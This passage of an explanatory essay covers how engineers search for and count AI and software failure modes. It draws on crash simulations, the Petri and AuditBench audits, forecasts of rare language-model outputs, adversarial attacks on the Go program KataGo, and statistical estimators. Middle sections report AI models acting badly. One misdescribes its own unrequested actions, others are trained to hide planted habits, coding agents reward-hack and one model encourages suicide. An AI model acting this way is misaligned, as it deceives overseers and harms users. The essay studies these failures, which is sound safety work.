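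Those 2,530 crashes may come from very few failure modes, such as braking too late when the gap is short. Some may not be errors at all. In the most extreme scenario, the car is closing at 11 metres per second on a vehicle 13.5 metres ahead. After a reaction time of one second, a driver would have only about 2.5 metres left to lose that speed, and no ordinary car can brake that hard. A program that searches for crashes will also find unavoidable crashes like this one, and somebody has to remove them before the results go into a catalogue of errors.

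Preparing crash records for simulation used to take experts a long time. Safa and colleagues use a language model to read the text and sketch in an American crash report and write a description of the crash. Another program then builds the simulation from that description. Details missing from the report, such as exact speeds, can vary from run to run. The 2,000 variations they ran consistently reproduced the intended traffic violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane.

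### One model tests another

A conversation has too many possible forms for four numbers to describe it, so researchers have language models invent the situations. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the researcher starts with a short instruction called a seed. A seed might have the model under test find private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write messages, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

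For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each tried 181 seed instructions on every model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts for each model. Among the models of January 2026, Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and misdescribed them when questioned. An engineer could start a catalogue entry from that description, but couldn't tell from the scores how often the behaviour occurs. As Anthropic points out, a score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

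Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a full catalogue in *WeirdChat*. They searched six open models for harmful or strange replies to a single message, both by gradually changing prompts to bring out a behaviour and by testing huge numbers of prompts. They grouped the results into more than 1,300 patterns and ran the prompts many times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of replies and others in almost all of them. One model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Another encouraged a user to commit suicide to save the family money.

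Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why either happens, so the entries list triggers and rates but no causes or remedies. They also had to correct the judge repeatedly, because search programs exploit any gap in its instructions. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm.

### Forecasting errors that have not appeared

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict errors too rare to show up in testing. A model that answers a question safely in every test may still have a small chance of giving a dangerous answer. In most of their experiments, they chose one dangerous sentence and calculated the probability that the model would write it in reply to each question. This takes much less computation than running each question millions of times.

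They then looked at how the risk from the worst question grows with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 10 questions has a one in 10⁸ chance of getting the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 100 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 1,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a one in ten chance. A developer who asked 100 questions once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could still predict a dangerous answer by the time users had asked 10,000.

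The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time, though it doesn't have to halve. Jones and colleagues estimate the factor from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

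Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. But the forecasts depend on users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the sample, which another language model wrote. Users who want dangerous information will change their questions when the first ones fail. The method also requires the developer to name the behaviour beforehand, so it can estimate how often that behaviour occurs but can't discover kinds of failure the developer hasn't named.

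### Failures that may never happen in use

A search can produce failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Adaptive stress testing guards against this by scoring how likely each failure is, but the scores are only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities, and simulators have their own faults.

Xun and colleagues measured how closely examples produced by a search resemble those that arise naturally. One task was to find cases where a model used a swear word when asked what "get sandbagged" means. The natural examples were mostly ordinary explanations with a swear word in them. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal numbers to make swearing more likely, it produced strings of nonsense. When they gave it instructions written by another language model, its replies were more readable but still unrepresentative.

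No method tested was both low-compute and representative. The low-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on natural examples matched them after about a million runs, but most of that effort went into finding the examples, which is the work a search is supposed to save. The main tests used a tiny model and answers of at most 50 tokens. The low-compute methods did no better in a few tests on much larger models.

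An unrepresentative example can still reveal a real weakness, and its importance depends on the number of users. A one-in-a-billion error hardly matters for a robot in one lobby, but people send language models billions of messages a day. If someone tries to cause the error deliberately, its natural frequency also no longer predicts how often it will happen.

### What the searchers did not think of

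A search covers only the situations its designers let it reach. Zhou's program could vary only four numbers on a straight road, so it could never have found a car that drives away from a school bus. Like Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, it started from crashes that people had caused, so it could miss errors that only machines make.

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the errors themselves. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses. It identified the habit in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat, and in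 58.0% with the best additional tool.

When the auditor could also read transcripts from Petri's standard seeds, it succeeded in only 30.9% of investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that those seeds mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The transcripts helped the auditor identify a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17. But for a habit concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit, so auditors may not find the same share of errors that arise by accident.

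An audit can also give different results for the same model, depending on what the auditor has read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which in their study means using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. In one pairing of auditor and agent, the average score on a ten-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the agent's earlier behaviour. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor read only a summary of the test that had produced those records, so the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a better idea of what to try.

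Giving the auditor a real codebase to work from had the opposite effect in two pairings, cutting the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one of them. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had supplied similar material to make tests harder to recognise, and found no significant change in the rate of reward hacking. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor didn't think of the right situation.

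### A weakness that survived repair

The best-documented case of an error that engineers found by search and then failed to remove comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it, and the new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

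The attacker doesn't play Go well. It lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. This cyclic attack also works against other strong Go programs, and according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can carry it out. Such a position would rarely arise in ordinary play, so millions of normal games might not have revealed the weakness.

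KataGo's developer started training the program on cyclic positions in December 2022, and the program soon beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also repaired KataGo themselves over nine rounds, each time training it against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and 64 positions are enough to make it superhuman.

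| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

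The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But the last attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computing used for the version it beat. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness. No later study seems to have produced a Go program that can withstand a newly trained attacker.

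KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained that cyclic positions vary in so many ways, such as the size of the ring, that the number of combinations is enormous. People handle the variations easily once they understand the idea, but the program seems to learn them piecemeal.

The outcome is better for cataloguing these errors than for repairing them. All but one of the attacks in the table belong under one heading, "fails to protect a ring of its own stones". Someone who read that entry in 2022 could have predicted most of what went wrong over the next two years. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture.

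*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a less predictable case, involving a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

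### Searching people

Optimists can accept all these limits and reply that nobody can search people for errors this way, except in limited experiments. The Go attackers learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, but a human professional would adapt from game to game. Nobody can put a driver through 11,000 near-collisions or calculate the exact probability that a doctor would have given a different answer.

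Amateurs can see the danger to the ring that KataGo misses, but that doesn't show that human players have no blind spots. Nobody has been able to train an attacker against a professional whose play stays fixed, so people may have weaknesses like KataGo's that nobody has found.

The experiments that researchers can run on people cover much less ground. The fictitious résumés tested one suspected bias, and the fingerprint researchers chose lookalike prints because they expected them to be difficult. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan came closer to an automated search in 2020, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*. In one of their experiments, people chose repeatedly between two options, and a program decided when each option would pay a reward. It had to offer the same number of rewards on both, but it timed them so that people usually chose the option it was steering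 them towards. The researchers trained the program against a neural network that imitated human choices, because no person could have sat through enough rounds.

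## How many failure modes are still missing

The number of errors engineers have found is a poor guide to how many remain. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial program. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in parts of the program that had almost no failures afterward. One explanation is that the testers worked hardest on those parts and removed most of their faults. A long list of errors may therefore come from a bad machine or from a thorough search.

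Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap butterflies, because they can count only the species they catch. Statisticians have methods for estimating from the catch how much is missing. The same methods work for errors and require only a count of how often each failure mode has appeared.

### Counting the modes that appeared once

The unseen share is the chance that the next error is of a new kind. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method. If *n* errors have been observed so far and *f*₁ failure modes have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is *f*₁/*n*.

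To see why, imagine writing each of the *n* errors on a card, shuffling the cards and turning them over one by one. The last card shows a new failure mode only if no other card shows the same one. The chance of this is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of modes that appeared once. If errors keep arriving in the same way as before, the next error has about the same chance of being new.

Suppose engineers have sorted 1,000 errors made by a fleet of delivery robots into failure modes, and 25 modes appeared once and 10 appeared twice. The estimated chance that the next error will be of a new kind is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.8%.

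An unseen share of 2.5% could come from a few missing modes or from thousands of very rare ones. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the minimum number of missing modes, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of modes that appeared twice. For the robots this is 625/20, so at least about 31 are missing.

The formula would be exact if all the failure modes were equally common. Suppose each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The probability that a given mode appears once is λe^(−λ), and the probability that it appears twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the first probability and dividing by twice the second gives e^(−λ), which is the probability that the mode doesn't appear at all. In practice some modes are much rarer than others, which makes the formula's estimate too low, so the robots could have 31 missing modes or 31,000.

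Chao's formula therefore can't show whether Koopman is right that the supply of rare situations is practically endless. How much that matters depends on how likely the next error is to be of a new kind, which the Good–Turing method estimates. If 600 of the 1,000 errors had been the only examples of their kind, the next error would, by this estimate, have a 60% chance of being of a new kind, and the catalogue would be of little use for predicting it.

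Both formulas count a scratched parcel the same as a broken leg, so cataloguers should also make a separate estimate for serious errors. If 12 of the 1,000 errors injured somebody, and six of those 12 were the only examples of their kind, the unseen share among injuries is about 50%. This figure is very rough because it is based on only 12 cases, but it is a much better warning than the 2.5%.

### Software testing as a hunt for species

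Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this reasoning to software testing, including fuzzing. In fuzzing, one program sends another huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any exposes a fault. Böhme treats the inputs as a sample of animals and the program's behaviours as species. For example, inputs that take the same path through the code could count as one species. An input can belong to several species at once.

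This helps when testing has produced no errors to sort, because the tester can still count species of ordinary behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a shorter paper on the same approach, explains that the chance of discovering a new species is then an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error. It also gives a way to extrapolate how far this bound would fall with more testing. Suppose a tester has run 100 million inputs and 50 species have appeared exactly once. The next input has about a one in two million chance of doing something new, so its chance of exposing an error is no higher than that.

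According to *STADS*, the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*, whatever the mix of common and rare species. With 1,000 observations, the typical error is therefore at most about three percentage points. The estimate is usually much more accurate than this bound requires, as the narrower interval for the robots suggests.

However, the result applies to the inputs the testing program generates, which may differ from those users will send. Deliberate search has the same problem. It favours situations likely to produce errors, so dividing *f*₁ by *n* gives the chance that the next error the search finds will be new. To estimate the unseen share in ordinary use, engineers need errors from ordinary use or from a random sample of it, such as the conversations OpenAI replayed to its new models.

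### What a clean record proves

The most serious errors may never have happened, so there are no cases to sort. Statisticians then use the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The engineer who needed 149 clean runs to rule out a 2% error rate used the same calculation.

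Engineers can also use the rule to check a catalogue. They would stop adding entries and sort the next 300 errors under the existing headings. If every error fits, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all errors are of kinds missing from the catalogue.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do that.

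Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths to estimate its rate to within 20%. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Checking the rate of more common events takes much less driving. Police and other records show about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving about four million miles without an injury.

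Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and was adding about two million a week that October. At that rate, its total would reach 275 million miles in about March 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows. Reaching 8.8 billion miles at the same rate would take more than 80 years.

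The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The human death rate is also an awkward standard because it covers every kind of road and vehicle. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcycle deaths are about 20 times as frequent per mile as road deaths overall. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate, and driverless cars would need more miles to show that they match it.

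The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year calculation "just silly" and asked why anyone would test only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini replied on a mailing list for safety engineers that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before allowing its mass use (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). With 100,000 cars on the road, mass use has already begun, and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

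Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing cars in stages, starting with limited use and expanding as safe driving justifies more confidence. This limits the harm from early errors, but a small fleet takes longer to encounter rare ones.

Even 275 million miles of driving without a death would leave the catalogue of failure modes incomplete. That record would put an upper bound on the total death rate, but hundreds of unknown failure modes could remain, each too rare to have killed anyone yet.

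### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that about a third of the faults in Adams's data on large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test lasts that long, so such faults come to light only when many customers run the same software and somebody collects their reports.

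A few faults cause most software failures, according to *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, a 1993 paper by IBM engineer Richard Linger on a method for writing software with very few faults. Failure rates differed by a factor of about 10,000 between faults, and under 3% of the faults caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures.

A short catalogue would cover most errors, which is encouraging, but the remaining faults are numerous and hard to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults that each cause an error once in 5,000 years. A computer running it would produce one of these errors about every five years, and for a very long time nearly all of them would be new.

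Testing looks more effective at the start than it will be later because it finds the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with failures recorded while testers repaired a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Each repair tended to remove a rarer fault than the last, so it improved reliability less.

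Repairs can also add faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next repair is as likely to reduce the software's reliability as to increase it. At that point, a longer catalogue of faults may help developers warn users but not decide what to change.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free test should give someone who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) by their formula. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million.

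Critical equipment in airliners has to meet a far stricter standard, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the formula above, engineers would need a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of another billion without one.

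Engineers usually have an opinion about a program's reliability before they test it, because they know how they designed it and how similar products have performed. A short test adds little to what they already believed. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers run a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without one. To justify this, they would have had to believe before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

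Cheaper computing has since let engineers simulate much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but argue that other doubts then limit what engineers can claim. The simulated environment may be wrong, or the program that judges each test may miss failures. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

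### Pooling the experience of a fleet

Optimists can reply that a fleet gathers experience faster than any person. A fleet driving two million miles a week will meet an error that occurs once in ten million miles about every five weeks, while a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years. If the fleet drove for 15 weeks without the error, its operator could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten million miles.

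The same reasoning applies to Adams's rarest faults. A fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years on one computer will cause about one error a year across 5,000 computers that run constantly. Rare errors appear even sooner in a language model with millions of users, but somebody has to check enough of its answers to find them.

But the comparison with one driver is unfair to people, who together have a great deal of driving experience. Kalra and Paddock put American driving at nearly three trillion miles a year. If all those drivers were prone to an error that occurs once in ten million miles, they would make it about 300,000 times a year, but almost none of these errors would enter a common record. SHRP 2, which put cameras in volunteers' cars, covered about 35 million miles, so it would have recorded the error three or four times.

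Human drivers drive far more than machines do, so the machine's advantage is the record it keeps of its driving. The record helps only if somebody notices the error. If the operator's monitoring catches one case in ten, an error that happens every five weeks will take about a year, on average, to enter the catalogue.

### When every copy shares the error

Pooling works because the cars run the same software, but they also share its faults. Linger points out that factories check samples because their products vary, whereas copies of a program are identical "bit for bit". Another copy of the driving software adds miles without adding an independent check. If the software misjudges a certain kind of trailer, every car with that version will misjudge it too.

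The danger depends on the trigger. An odd trailer will usually affect one car at a time, and the operator may be able to repair the fault after the first case. A power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city could stop hundreds of cars within minutes. Human drivers also make errors at dark junctions, but their errors vary from driver to driver.

Using software from several companies helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

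Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But the same inputs are hard for both, so they fail together on one input in 10,000, even if each fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs.

People also share errors, as when some pairs of fingerprints misled several examiners. Identical copies of a program share far more of their errors, although random variation in a language model's output can still make two copies give different answers.

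### What has to stay the same

The estimates assume that the errors are independent of each other, that analysts sort them consistently, and that neither the software nor its surroundings change.

Shared triggers break the assumption of independence. If 200 delivery robots stop during one power cut and an analyst adds 200 errors to the original 1,000, the estimated unseen share falls from 2.5% to about 2.1%, although nobody has learned anything about the other failure modes. If the analyst instead counts the power cut as one event, and it is the first of its kind, the estimate rises to 2.6%. Salako and Muhammad accept that their assumption of independent decisions is an approximation.

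Inconsistent sorting can distort the estimates more. An analyst who gives each of the 1,000 errors its own heading will estimate the unseen share at 100%, while one who files them all under "malfunction" will estimate it at zero. Giving separate headings to just ten errors that belong to common failure modes raises *f*₁ from 25 to 35, the estimated unseen share to 3.5%, and Chao's minimum from 31 missing modes to 61.

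The right level of detail depends on what the catalogue is for. One broad heading was enough to predict most of KataGo's later defeats, but separate headings for each size and shape of ring may better match what the program still has to learn. Two estimates of the share of failure modes still missing are comparable only if they sort failures by the same rule.

Selective reporting can also distort the count. Users may be more likely to report a bizarre error than the tenth example of a familiar one, which would make the unseen share look too large. Confidential reports from pilots could have the same bias. A random sample of everything the machine or person did would avoid this bias, but somebody would have to search the sample for unreported errors.

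How a machine fails depends as much on its surroundings as on the machine itself. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If a robotaxi company expands from a desert city to a snowy one, its count of failure modes from the desert doesn't show how many more it will find in the snow.

A software update can remove old failure modes and introduce new ones, so strictly the count has to start again. If a company updates its software every four weeks and its fleet drives two million miles a week, each version covers eight million miles. Even if a certain kind of error never occurs in that distance, the rule of three only gives an upper limit on its rate of about one in 2.7 million miles. Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they have good reason to think the new version is at least as safe, and Salako and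 Muhammad cite methods for this. But Waymo presumably also thought its August 2025 release was at least as safe as the previous version. Records of human errors can accumulate for decades because people change slowly.

### What Waymo's public figures allow

A company would need to publish four things to give a useful estimate for an AI system in use: the number of errors, how many failure modes appeared once and how many twice, the rule for sorting errors into failure modes, and the software version. The public totals for Waymo's school-bus violations are too vague for this because they aren't divided by cause.

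Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Suppose they include the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report and the violation that followed the remote worker's wrong answer. Then the other 11 have no published cause. If each of the 11 had its own new cause, 12 failure modes would have appeared once, including the remote worker's wrong answer, and the estimated unseen share would be 12/24, or 50%. If all 11 had one of the two known causes, and at least one of them involved a remote worker, no failure mode would have appeared only once and the estimate would be zero.

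Waymo's logs could narrow this range considerably, though the violations also came from more than one version of its software. Companies have commercial incentives to keep such records private. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini called for ways to counter these incentives so that engineers could learn from one another's systems.
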